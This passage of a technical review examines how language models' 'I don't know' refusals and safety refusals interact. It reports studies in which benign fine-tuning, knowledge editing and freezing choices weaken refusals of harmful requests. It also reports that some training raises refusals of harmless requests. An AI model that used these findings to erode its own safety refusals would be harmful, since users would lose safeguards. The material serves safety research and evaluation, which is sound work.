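The choice of questions may have inflated the overlap. Most of the topics are sensitive, so the models may treat a question about a fictional person's phone number as both private and unanswerable. The researchers also kept only sets on which all six models behaved correctly, which removed borderline cases.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller overlap using ordinary trivia. One pair of questions was who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarity between the knowledge and safety directions was 0.19, an angle of about 79 degrees. Random directions in that model typically have similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but modest. The two studies used different models and questions. Itai and colleagues also measured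 each direction at the layer where it most affected behaviour, while Son and colleagues reported the layer where the two directions agreed most.

In both studies, the overlap affected behaviour. Son and colleagues added each direction to the models' internal vectors, which generally made the models refuse more questions that they would otherwise have answered, though the effect was much stronger in Llama than in Gemma. Itai and colleagues also subtracted directions, and found that changing either the knowledge or the safety direction affected the other kind of refusal. In one example, Qwen3-4B didn't recognise the name of a supposed film character and gave no answer. After the researchers subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who doesn't exist.

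They also computed a direction for declining ambiguous questions. Changing it affected knowledge refusals but not safety refusals. So making a model more likely to answer may or may not weaken its safety refusals, depending on what changes inside it.

### Training one kind of refusal changes the other

Son and colleagues built their further-trained models using two existing methods. CRaFT trains a model to decline questions it can't answer. FalseReject trains it to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones that sound harmful. They tried each method alone, one after the other in both orders, and both mixed together. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and on the half of XSTest made up of safe requests that sound dangerous.

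| Training | Trivia: correct | Trivia: wrong | Trivia: declined | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Knowledge only | 52% | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Safety only | 49% | 19% | 32% | 12% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 57% | 12% | 30% | 15% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 42% | 8% | 50% | 75% |
| Mixed | 38% | 14% | 48% | 16% |

Every version refused at least 97% of XSTest's unsafe requests, but training had other side effects. Knowledge training alone more than doubled the share of harmless requests that Llama refused. Safety training alone nearly doubled the share of trivia questions Llama declined, and almost all of the added refusals replaced correct answers. The same training raised Qwen's share by 15 percentage points, but its added refusals were more useful, because about 10 of those points came from questions it had otherwise answered wrong.

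Training on knowledge first and safety second worked best. The reverse order made Llama refuse three-quarters of the harmless requests and lowered its MMLU score by 16 points. Switching from knowledge first to safety first also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 18% to 66% for Qwen and from 32% to 84% for Gemma.

Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses answering in general before knowledge training can make refusal more selective. Another possibility is that the last stage has the most influence, since knowledge training alone also made Llama and Qwen refuse many harmless requests. That doesn't explain Gemma, which refused 80% of harmless requests after safety training alone but only 32% when knowledge training came first. If the last stage matters most, anyone adding facts should be concerned, because fact training usually comes after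 the developer's safety training. But the models in these experiments were trained to refuse more, so the results don't show how the two kinds of refusal behave when new facts weaken one of them.

### How harmless fine-tuning affects safety refusals

A larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), tested 138 versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. All the versions had been fine-tuned on harmless data. The researchers gave each version 288 harmful requests and counted its refusals as weakened if the share it complied with had risen by at least 10 percentage points. Refusals weakened in 84 of the 138 versions.

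The table covers the 105 versions of the seven standard models, each trained with LoRA on 1,600 examples. The eighth model, a mixture-of-experts model, showed smaller rises.

| Training data | Content | Versions with weakened refusals | Median rise in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
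| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3 of 21 | A few points at most |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

The three exceptions for GSM8K were all versions of OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance with harmful requests rose by 23 to 35 points. Compliance also typically differed by 5 points, and sometimes by as much as 26, across three training runs with the same model and data, so one safe run doesn't guarantee that the next will be safe.

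Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on the instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59% with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. For Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 23% to 34% with LoRA and 41% to 71% with full fine-tuning. The researchers applied LoRA only to the attention projections, so the results might differ for LoRA on the feed-forward blocks, which Pletenev and colleagues used to add facts.

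Refusals also began to weaken early. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 points in total, and 9 of those points came within only the first 200 examples.

Cao and colleagues then checked whether the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained linear probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones in at least 99.8% of pairs, even in models that complied with most harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

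These models apparently still represented a request as harmful but were less likely to refuse it. The probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect, and they worked less well on requests from other collections. It is also unknown whether the change just before the answer causes the compliance. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuning weakened the link between recognising harm and refusing. A similar weakening is one of the two ways that knowledge refusals might fail.

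An earlier paper, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), may help explain why this link is fragile. It compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the places where internal states most affected factual judgements were almost identical in both versions (correlations of at least 0.98). The direction separating true statements from false ones also changed little, but the direction for refusing harmful requests changed considerably. Refusal therefore depends more on the later training than factual knowledge does.

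Fact training can resemble either kind of data. "Who manages the warehouse in Porto?", answered with just a name, is closer to an exam question. "Write a short introduction to our Porto team", answered in a few helpful paragraphs, is closer to Alpaca. Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the second format is more likely to weaken safety refusals. But short factual questions and answers eliminated knowledge refusals in Pletenev and colleagues' experiment, so the short format might be relatively safe for safety refusals and still eliminate knowledge refusals. Training on the same facts in each format, then testing both kinds of refusal, would show whether this trade-off exists.

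### Safety refusals after thousands of edits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from KBLaM's, ran a more specific test of direct editing in *SAME*. They made thousands of harmless edits to Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B using MEMIT and two newer methods, NSE and AlphaEdit. After each batch, they asked the model malicious questions and used an automatic classifier to count unsafe replies. The table shows the share of Llama's replies that were unsafe.

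| Edits | MEMIT | NSE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 12.3% | 12.3% |
| 500 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| 1,500 | 12.7% | 13.1% | 16.7% |
| 2,000 | 13.3% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| 2,500 | 14.9% | 16.4% | 17.9% |

Qwen started at 9.7%. After 3,500 edits, it was at 10.7% with MEMIT and 17.4% with NSE. With AlphaEdit, it reached 15.6% after 3,000 edits, and the model had collapsed by 3,500.

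Small differences here may be noise. The paper's percentages are consistent with a test of 700 questions, which would give the unedited Llama's 12.3% a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 15%. The paper also reports both 7.4% and 9.1% for Qwen after the same 1,000 NSE edits. MEMIT's increases could therefore be due to chance, but AlphaEdit's rise to 21.0% almost certainly is not.

AlphaEdit's later fall to 17.9% isn't necessarily an improvement. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's general ability may have declined, and a model that can no longer write coherently will give fewer harmful answers. The edits also replaced true facts with false ones, so adding facts about new subjects might have a different effect. The increases are much smaller than those Cao and colleagues found with instruction data, but the two studies used different models, questions and scoring.

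Wang and colleagues' own editing method, SAME, steers each edit towards the internal states associated with safe replies. It also allows only weight changes that should barely affect existing knowledge or the model's handling of harmful questions. After 2,500 edits, Llama gave unsafe replies to 12.6% of the harmful questions, about the same as before editing. But it preferred the true answer to the false one for only 67% of facts about similar subjects, compared with 74% after MEMIT. The researchers did not test whether the edited models still declined questions they couldn't answer.

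### Testing both kinds of refusal

Anyone adding facts to a model should test both kinds of refusal before and after, because neither test can replace the other. The safety test should include both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. An ability test such as MMLU helps identify models that seem safe only because they have stopped working properly. If the facts are trained into the weights, the tests should be repeated after each new training run.

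If the facts go into the attention memory, the evaluator should run the safety test at each knowledge base size, because crowding could weaken any safety instructions in the prompt. The published refusal tests of KBLaM and SR-KI cover only questions whose answers are missing from the knowledge base.

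## Penalising changes in retrieval and in answers

Yu and colleagues suggested two remedies but did not test them. One is to add "retrieval-level losses (e.g., KL regularization)", which would train the attention step itself to respond differently when a fact is missing. KL divergence compares one probability distribution, P, with another, Q, by adding up P × log(P/Q) over all the options, but the preprint doesn't say what SR-KI's attention should be compared with. It could reasonably be compared with an even spread over all the facts or with the model's own attention before supervised training. There appears to be no published test of either on a system like SR-KI, so the formulas below show how one could build each loss.

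### Pulling attention towards an even spread

Let pₘ be the share of the retrieval layer's attention to facts that goes to fact m, out of M facts. The divergence from an even spread, u, is:

KL(p‖u) = Σₘ pₘ log(M pₘ)

The divergence is zero when every fact gets the same share of the attention, and log M when one fact gets all of it. Suppose the KB holds ten facts, but not who manages the Porto warehouse. When an employee asks for that name, the fact about the Lisbon warehouse's manager gets 0.91 of the attention and each of the other nine facts gets 0.01. The divergence is then 0.91 × log 9.1 + 9 × 0.01 × log 0.1, or about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), out of a maximum of about 2.3 (log 10).

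The combined training loss would be:

L = L_lm + L_a + β KL(p‖u)

L_lm is the next-token loss, L_a is SR-KI's existing attention loss, and β sets the strength of the penalty. L_a would apply only to answerable questions and the penalty only to unanswerable ones. The penalty would give unanswerable questions an attention target, which they now lack. SR-KI's training batches already contain enough unanswerable questions to try this.

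The main danger is that the penalty weakens retrieval on answerable questions, because the same adapters produce the scores for answerable and unanswerable ones. The easiest way to flatten attention is to shrink the query vectors, which narrows the gaps between scores on every question. If the correct fact scores 8 higher than 999 others with equal scores, it gets 75% of the attention to facts. Halving the query vectors cuts the gap to 4 and the correct fact's share to 5%.

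SR-KI's attention loss might not prevent this. It divides the scores by a temperature of 0.05, so the loss is close to zero once the right entry scores 0.4 higher than each of 99 wrong ones, even though ordinary attention would be almost flat at that gap. The adapters could satisfy both losses by ranking the facts correctly while attending to the right one only slightly more than the others. Only the next-token loss would still push them to attend to it more strongly.

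The penalty could also be too weak to matter. In Yu and colleagues' attention maps, the colour scales stop at 0.18. If one of ten facts got 0.18 and the others shared the rest equally, the divergence would be only 0.03 nats. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 first, as the attention loss does, would raise it to almost 2.3. Whoever builds the penalty therefore has to choose a temperature as well as β.

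The order of the two distributions in the penalty also matters. As written, the penalty pushes down the top fact's score with a strength of 0.37 when that fact has 0.91 of the attention, but only 0.01 when it has 0.999, so it nearly stops working in the worst cases. Swapping the distributions to KL(u‖p) raises these strengths to 0.81 and 0.90.

Even if attention is perfectly flat across the facts, they could still take attention away from the question and any instruction to decline, because adding the same amount to every fact's score leaves the penalty unchanged. The model would also still have to learn that flat attention means it should refuse, which again depends on the next-token loss.

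### Keeping attention close to its earlier state

The other version keeps a frozen copy of the adapters from before supervised training and compares the two:

L = L_lm + L_a + β KL(p_before‖p_after)

This allows the new adapters to give a near match slightly more attention than the other facts if the earlier adapters did. The penalty grows only if supervised training widens the difference.

The penalty must apply only to unanswerable questions. In the earlier made-up example of ten entries, widening the gaps between scores produces a divergence of 0.2 nats when only a near match is present and 1.0 nats when the correct fact is present. A penalty on all questions would therefore penalise the useful change five times as heavily as the harmful one.

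A more basic problem is that the earlier state may not be worth preserving. Before supervised training, SR-KI works much like the KBLaM baseline. At the training size of 1,000 entries, KBLaM refused about as well as SR-KI, so the penalty would have little to restore. The penalty might help more if training included larger KBs, but the earlier state would also be a less reliable reference at those sizes.

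Training with either version of the penalty should use unanswerable questions that have near matches in the KB, as a demanding refusal test does, because without near matches the penalty may have nothing to correct.

A first experiment could train SR-KI with several values of β, including zero, and measure refusal recall and correct IDs at 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000 entries. If recall rises only as correct IDs fall, the penalty is just making the model more reluctant to answer.

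### Adding a "no match" entry

An alternative to flattening attention is to add a permanent entry to the KB, with a trained key and value, that stands for "no stored fact answers this". This entry would count as the correct one for an unanswerable question, so SR-KI's attention loss could be used with its formula unchanged. For an answerable question, it would be one more wrong entry that the correct entry has to outscore.

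The entry would act as a learned cut-off, since a fact would have to score higher than it to get most of the attention. Its value could also provide a consistent signal for refusal, whereas the average produced by flat attention changes with the contents of the KB. Neither KBLaM nor SR-KI has such an entry, and the idea is untested in these systems.

Crowding would affect it too. Suppose the "no match" entry scores 3, irrelevant facts score 0 and a correct fact scores 6.

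| Facts in the KB | "No match" share, answer missing | Correct fact's share, answer present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 93% |
| 100 | 17% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 28% |

Selecting the top 100 facts would keep the shares at the middle row's level, provided the selection never drops the "no match" entry. Reducing the weight of the facts, as KBLaM does, would restore the entry's share but also shrink the correct fact's share, which could make the model decline questions it can answer. A near match that scores above 3 would still outscore the entry, so the entry's training also needs to include near matches.

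### Which attention to penalise

Wang and colleagues had already argued against this kind of training when they introduced KBLaM, whose attention learned to find the right facts from question-and-answer training alone. They warned that regularising the attention would be difficult and "potentially counterproductive", because it is unclear which tokens, heads or layers to target. KBLaM's Llama model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so a 20-token question produces 20,480 attention distributions to choose from.

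SR-KI answers part of this objection. Its search picks out one retrieval layer, and supervising that layer greatly improved retrieval. But it averages the scores over every token in the question, including words such as "the" that needn't attend to a particular fact, and its formulas don't distinguish between heads. The search looked for the layer where a correct fact helps most, which may not be the layer where the model detects that a fact is missing. One could look for that second layer by flattening attention in one layer at a time on unanswerable questions and checking where refusals increase.

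Research on knowledge editing suggests that attention penalties can work and that the choice of heads matters. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from KBLaM's, examines prompts that mention an edited subject. After ROME edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, the model tended to answer "New York" even when asked about the tower's colour. Some attention heads had begun to attend too strongly to the tower's name. Copying the original attention weights back into ten consecutive layers made the correct answers more likely, so the change in attention was at least partly responsible for the errors.

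Their method, SADR, adds a KL penalty that keeps attention close to what it was before the edit. The penalty applies only to heads that attend to the edited subject more than any head in that layer did before the edit. The table shows how often GPT-J preferred the true answer to the edited one in two tests, and how often it gave the edited answer to a rephrased question.

| | Before editing | ROME | ROME with SADR |
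|---|---|---|---|
| Other properties of the edited subject | 80% | 12% | 28% |
| Similar subjects, with the edited fact in the prompt | 62% | 30% | 49% |
| Edited fact, rephrased | 18% | 99.6% | 96.4% |

SADR recovered only part of the loss and slightly weakened the edit. Penalising every head gave worse results for both the edit and unrelated facts. For SR-KI, this suggests a narrower penalty that applies only when a fact gets more attention on an unanswerable question than any fact did before supervised training. But SADR changes one fact at a time and protects attention between words of the prompt. Its main tests all have a correct answer, so they don't show whether it preserves refusals.

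### Penalising changes in the answers

A penalty on the model's output does not require choosing heads and layers, because there is only one distribution over the next word. Researchers have tested this approach on facts added through the weights and got good results, but they mostly did not measure refusal.

Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation to reduce the wrong answers that new facts cause. They first trained the model for one pass on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on known and new facts together, with the loss:

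L = L_task + λ KL(teacher‖student)

L_task is the usual next-token loss, and the second term compares the two models' probabilities at each position. With λ = 1, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts (within 1.5 points). Held-out accuracy ended at 91%, compared with 78% to 84% for methods that restrict changes to the weights.

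Self-distillation also helped Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, especially on facts that these models had answered correctly only with some prompts. Ordinary training lowered accuracy on those facts by 18 to 19 points, and self-distillation prevented about 90% of that loss. On the Alpaca instructions, it reduced the drop in held-out accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 without lowering the quality of the model's replies.

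A model can learn new facts while a penalty holds it to a teacher that doesn't know them, because minimising the combined loss produces a compromise between the new answers and the teacher's predictions. Suppose the teacher starts its reply with "Sorry" 70% of the time and with the correct word 1% of the time. With λ at 1, and leaving out the temperature that Kaplan and colleagues also apply, the combined loss is lowest when the student starts with the correct word 50.5% of the time and with "Sorry" 35% of the time. The correct word is then the most likely start, but the refusal doesn't disappear as it would under ordinary training.

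Self-distillation can protect refusals only if the teacher still refuses, which Kaplan and colleagues did not test. Their teacher may have stopped refusing, because it had already been trained on 8,000 questions that all had answers, and Pletenev and colleagues' results suggest that far fewer can remove refusals. Anyone using self-distillation for this purpose should take the teacher from before any such training, or check that it still declines.

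Shen and colleagues did measure refusal, and they applied the penalty to questions where refusal matters. For each training example, their method, SEAT, replaces only the subject with an invented one, so a question about the Lisbon warehouse might become one about a warehouse in "Velmora". It then penalises the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions for the altered text. If the original model would decline to name the Velmora warehouse's manager, the fine-tuned model learns to decline too, while still learning who manages the Lisbon warehouse.

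When Llama 3 8B was trained on one set of invented facts, the penalty raised the share of appropriate refusals from zero under full fine-tuning to 63%. Also freezing most of the weights raised it to 95%. Models trained with both learned the new facts almost perfectly and still recalled 99% of the ordinary facts in a separate test, so they weren't refusing everything.

This is the most direct evidence that a KL penalty can protect knowledge refusals. The penalty needs no examples of refusals, but it relies on the original model to decline properly. If the original model would invent a manager for Velmora, the penalty would preserve that behaviour.

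### Changing the training text instead

*MIXSD* (2026) keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour without adding a penalty. It uses the original model to rewrite each training answer one token at a time. The original model generates most tokens with the correct answer in its prompt, and the rest, a randomly chosen share λ, without it. The model then trains on the mixed text as usual.

In the original training answers, the model gave 27% to 42% of tokens a probability below about 0.03%. In the text rewritten with λ at 0.3, it gave only 4% to 8% of tokens a probability that low. The table shows results for one set of invented facts with λ at 0.5. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge.

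| Model | Original ability | Ordinary training: facts recalled | Ordinary training: ability | MixSD: facts recalled | MixSD: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 | 99% | 14.3 | 97% | 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.6 | 100% | 43.2 | 89% | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 100% | 46.1 | 97% | 72.4 |

A larger λ doesn't always help. At 0.7, the 8-billion-weight model recalled only 73% of the new facts, and its general ability was slightly lower than at 0.5.

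After ordinary training on a larger set of facts, about half of the smallest model's wrong answers on MMLU contained invented names from the training set, though the questions were unrelated to them. With MixSD, at most 3.4% did. This matters for refusal because a model that gives the Lisbon manager's name when asked for Porto's is making a similar mistake.

However, the main experiments don't test whether the model declines unanswerable questions. If a model that declines well would, without help, start 70% of its answers about the new facts with "Sorry", a λ of 0.3 would put "Sorry" at the start of about 21% of the training answers for those facts. This might preserve some refusals, or it might teach the model to apologise before giving facts it has just learned. Anyone using MixSD should read a sample of the mixed answers before training on them.

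A related method has been tested on safety. *RoCo-ACE* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) added facts to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that also reads images. The model writes its own answer, and a teacher that is given the correct answer scores each word. Training moves the model towards the teacher's probabilities, especially for words the correct answer makes more likely. It also separately teaches key facts the model left out.

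| Training | Accuracy on new facts | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 82.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.1% | 30.9 |
| Self-distillation | 20.9% | 80.8 |
| RoCo-ACE | 27.6% | 81.5 |

Part of the fall in the safety score after ordinary fine-tuning may reflect general damage to the model, because its scores on unrelated visual tests also dropped sharply. Still, both forms of distillation kept the safety score within two points of the original. Hong and colleagues did not test knowledge refusals.

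### Using an output penalty with a knowledge base

Nobody appears to have tested these output methods on a system like KBLaM or SR-KI, but the comparison would be easy to set up because emptying the KB restores the original model. For each unanswerable question, training could penalise the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with the KB empty and with it loaded. This would train the adapters to keep irrelevant facts from changing the answer, without specifying how.

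This would suit a general assistant, but not a company that wants every answer to come from its records. That company would need a teacher that declines whenever the KB lacks the answer, such as the same system with a small KB, where refusal still works. The penalty would then train the system to respond with 10,000 irrelevant facts in its KB as it does with 100.

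## Freezing parts of the model

The other remedy that Yu and colleagues suggested but did not test is "freezing projection layers during full fine-tuning". SR-KI already freezes Qwen's own weights and trains only the adapters, so the suggestion seems to describe a further stage that would train Qwen's weights too. "Projection layers" most likely means the adapters, which would already be trained to find facts and would stay fixed while the rest of the model learned when to decline.

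### Holding retrieval fixed while the model learns to decline

In SR-KI as published, the adapters must find the right fact when there is one and trigger a refusal when there isn't, and training that improves one ability can damage the other. A further training stage could separate these tasks by leaving the adapters unchanged and training Qwen's own layers to decline when the adapters find only weak matches. This might happen when an employee asks who manages the Porto warehouse, for example.

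Even with the adapters frozen, retrieval could still change. Each fact's key and value would stay the same, because they depend only on the sentence encoder and the adapters. But the query adapter multiplies a vector that comes from earlier layers, which the new training would alter, so the query could change. To keep the scores at the retrieval layer the same, one would also have to freeze everything before the 25th layer's attention, leaving only the rest of that layer, the last three layers and the output projection trainable.

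Those later layers would have limited evidence, because attention passes on only a fact's value, which encodes only the object, and not its key, which encodes the subject and relation. If the fact about the Lisbon warehouse's manager scores as highly as a correct match would, the later layers receive the manager's name with nothing to show that it belongs to Lisbon. The further stage might therefore help if the model is ignoring how weak a match is, but probably not if wrong facts are matching strongly.

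Another risk is that, once Qwen's weights can change, the model could memorise answers instead of reading them from the KB. Yu and colleagues' 150,000 training questions cover more than 140,000 triples. SR-KI already prevents memorisation of its letter IDs, because a fact's letter can change between training steps. The further stage could vary the objects in the same way. That stage would still change the base model, so emptying the KB would no longer restore the original.

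But "projection" could also refer to Qwen's own attention matrices. Yu and colleagues might mean freezing those and training the feed-forward blocks, or freezing both the matrices and the adapters. There appears to be no published test of any version. A useful test would run the further stage with only the matrices frozen, only the adapters frozen, both frozen, and neither frozen, then compare refusal recall and correct IDs at 40,000 entries.

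The available evidence on freezing comes from models without adapters, which learn facts or skills through their weights. It can't show whether the suggestion would work, but it shows what freezing each part of a model tends to protect.

### When freezing works by preventing learning

Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, but trained one part of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a time and froze the rest. The first column of the table lists the part they trained.

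| Part trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention keys | 0.6% | 92.7% |
| All attention projections | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward down-projection | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward gate and up-projections | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| Whole feed-forward block | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Every version learned the question format, scoring at least 94% on the known facts in its training set. But the versions that kept their old knowledge did so by not learning the new facts. If the 93.1% from attention-only training is the starting point, the model lost between 1.5 and 2 percentage points of old facts for every ten points of new facts it learned, whichever feed-forward part the researchers trained. Freezing changed how much the model learned but did not make that learning less harmful, as Kaplan and colleagues also conclude.

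The 8.6% for the down-projection is the result of ordinary training with these settings. It is not a limit on what that matrix can hold, since ROME and MEMIT insert facts by changing only down-projections.

A freeze that blocks new facts is useless to a company that wants to put facts into the weights, but it suits one that keeps its facts elsewhere and fine-tunes only to change how the model replies. On the Alpaca instructions, held-out accuracy fell 0.9 points from its peak with attention-only training and 7.4 points with ordinary training. The replies were modestly worse after attention-only training. An automatic judge preferred them 47% of the time, compared with 51% after ordinary training and 39% before any training.

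For SR-KI's further stage, this suggests freezing the feed-forward blocks to discourage memorisation. One reading of the proposal is to freeze Qwen's attention matrices and train the feed-forward blocks, which would encourage it. Model size may also matter. Kaplan and colleagues write that in models with 7 and 8 billion weights, training the whole attention block was not protective, and only training a single attention projection was.

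### Freezing that leaves room for new facts

A smaller set of facts gave a different result. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, each worded in four ways, over 40 passes. Aguilar counted a fact as recalled if the model ranked the right answer above nine wrong ones, and measured general ability as the lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%.

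| What Aguilar froze | General ability | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 57.7% | Not applicable |
| Nothing | 26.3% | 98.8% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| Attention and the 35% with the highest drift-values | 50.2% | 99.0% |
| Attention and the 35% with the highest Fisher scores | 51.1% | 98.9% |

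Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model almost to guessing, though Aguilar chose a learning rate intended to stress its abilities. Freezing parts of the model recovered much of the loss without visibly reducing recall.

The drift-value estimates how much a change to a weight would disturb the model. Suppose training changes two weights by 0.01 each. If their usual inputs are 3 and 0.5, their outputs change by 0.03 and 0.005. The drift-value multiplies the average squared input by the square of how strongly the output affects the next step. If both outputs affect the next step equally, the first weight scores 36 times as high and is the better one to freeze. About a third of the feed-forward weights accounted for 89% to 96% of the total score, so most weights could keep learning while disturbing the model relatively little.

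Fisher scores use the gradients of the model's loss instead. They worked about as well as the drift-values but require more computation. Aguilar calculated the drift-values by running the model just once on 12 short prompts.

Aguilar also gives a rule of thumb for judging whether selecting weights is worthwhile. It starts with the amount of ability still missing after fine-tuning with only attention frozen, which was 22 points here. Freezing a random 35% of the feed-forward weights should recover about 35% of that gap, or 8 points, and choosing them by drift-value instead should recover another 32%, or 7 points. The actual gains were 7 and 8 points, respectively.

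These results conflict with Kaplan and colleagues' less than they seem to. Learning 150 facts requires changing the model less than learning 8,000, and choosing an answer from ten is easier than producing one. The two studies also measured different losses. Freezing attention alone made almost no difference to Kaplan and colleagues' held-out facts but raised Aguilar's ability score by nine points. A company with 40,000 facts may not get 99% recall.

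Even the best selection left the model almost seven points below its original ability. Frozen weights still receive inputs from parts of the model that have changed, as SR-KI's query adapter would. Aguilar prevented this in an image classifier by cutting the connections from trainable neurons to frozen ones. With 70% of its neurons frozen, the classifier kept 57% accuracy on its old task, compared with 33% after gentle training of the whole network. When the connections were left in place, freezing carefully chosen neurons worked no better than freezing random ones. Such connections can't be cut cleanly in a language model, because all its layers read from and add to the same running vector.

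Wang, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *LoKI*, took a narrower approach to freezing. This is a different team from KBLaM's, and Wang and colleagues later published the method at the AAAI-26 conference. LoKI trains only selected rows of the feed-forward down-projections, in three steps:

1. Run the model on 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and estimate how much each row contributes to its answers.
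2. In every layer, select the same number of rows from those that contribute least.
3. Train the selected rows on the new task and freeze everything else.

At the reported 16 seconds per question, the first step would take about 13 hours for Llama 3.1 8B on one A100 GPU, but it is needed only once per model. Spreading the selected rows evenly across layers also matters. In a small Qwen model, LoKI lowered the average score on six general tests by 9%, compared with 30% when the same number of low-contribution rows were chosen without regard to layer.

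In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of calling software functions. LoKI, which trained 30% of the rows, lowered the average general score by 1.2%, while an existing LoRA-trained model had lost 16.1%. The two were about equally good at the new task (58.9% for LoKI and 58.3% for LoRA). LoKI trained 563 million weights and LoRA only 42 million, so training fewer weights doesn't guarantee less damage.

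This test taught a skill, and the team's other test taught a model to rank search results, so neither shows that LoKI can teach a company's facts. Kaplan and colleagues' 8.6% is a reason to doubt that it can, because they trained all of the down-projection's rows.

The function-calling test includes a category close to declining, called irrelevance. LoKI scored 82% to 88% and the LoRA model 88%. Wang and colleagues mark lower scores as better, but if the score counts cases in which the model rightly called no function, LoKI was slightly worse than LoRA at holding back. They give no score for the original Llama, so we can't tell how training changed this behavior under either reading of the score.

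### Freezing the output projection

Each row of the output projection scores one token. Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that much of a model's forgetting can occur in the rows for tokens that are rare in the new training text.

A token that never appears in the new text is never the correct next token, so training only lowers its score. Each gradient is tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides a weight's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size, so tiny gradients that always point the same way move the weight about as far as large ones.

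Han and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean text, with 1% of old text mixed in. They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's prediction loss on English and code.

| Rows of the output projection kept frozen | Forgetting removed | Effect on learning Korean |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.4% | −4.4% |
| 96.6%, chosen at random | 66.4% | −4.4% |
| 96.6%, those for the rarest tokens | 68.2% | −0.2% |
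| None, but with small updates damped | 72.1% | +0.3% |

Freezing rows by rarity kept most of the benefit with almost no loss in learning the Korean text, because the few rows left free were the ones needed for that text. The damping in the last row of the table comes from raising ε, a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator of each update. At the usual ε of 0.00000001, a steady gradient of 0.0000001 produces 91% of a full step, but raising ε to 0.0001 for the output projection reduces that to 0.1%. Both changes have to be made during training, since trying to undo the drift afterwards reversed less than 5% of the forgetting.

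This model uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them, so freezing the output projection also froze its input vectors. The benefit also depends on how unfamiliar the new text is. When Han and colleagues trained two models that use separate matrices for input and output on the English Alpaca instructions, freezing the output projection removed less than 3% of the forgetting. Warehouse facts written in ordinary English are probably closer to that case.

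The same process could in principle weaken refusals by lowering the score of "Sorry", which never appears in a training set of facts. But this can't be the main reason refusals disappear. Pletenev and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices on the feed-forward blocks, which left the output projection frozen, and their model still stopped declining after ten facts.

### What freezing does to refusals

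Pletenev and colleagues' setup also kept attention frozen, so freezing attention isn't enough to preserve knowledge refusals either. Freezing the feed-forward blocks doesn't reliably preserve safety refusals, because training attention alone on the Alpaca data weakened them in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, likewise found that freezing the layers where refusal of harmful requests appears to be located did not reliably preserve it.

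Shen and colleagues got an encouraging result by freezing weights scattered across the whole model. Their SEAT method combines this with a KL penalty, but they also tested freezing alone. When they froze a random 80% of Llama 3 8B's weights and taught it invented facts, the model appropriately declined 81% of unfamiliar questions, compared with none after full fine-tuning.

Choosing which weights to freeze more carefully helped a little. Freezing the smallest 80% raised the share to 86%, and freezing the 80% that mattered most for declining raised it to 91%. The 91% may be too high, because the researchers used the same questions to choose the weights and to test the model. With the KL penalty added, all three ways of choosing weights gave 94% or 95%, so a random choice is good enough when the penalty is used. Freezing 80% of the weights worked better than the other percentages they tried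 for this model and dataset, and they advise tuning the percentage for others.

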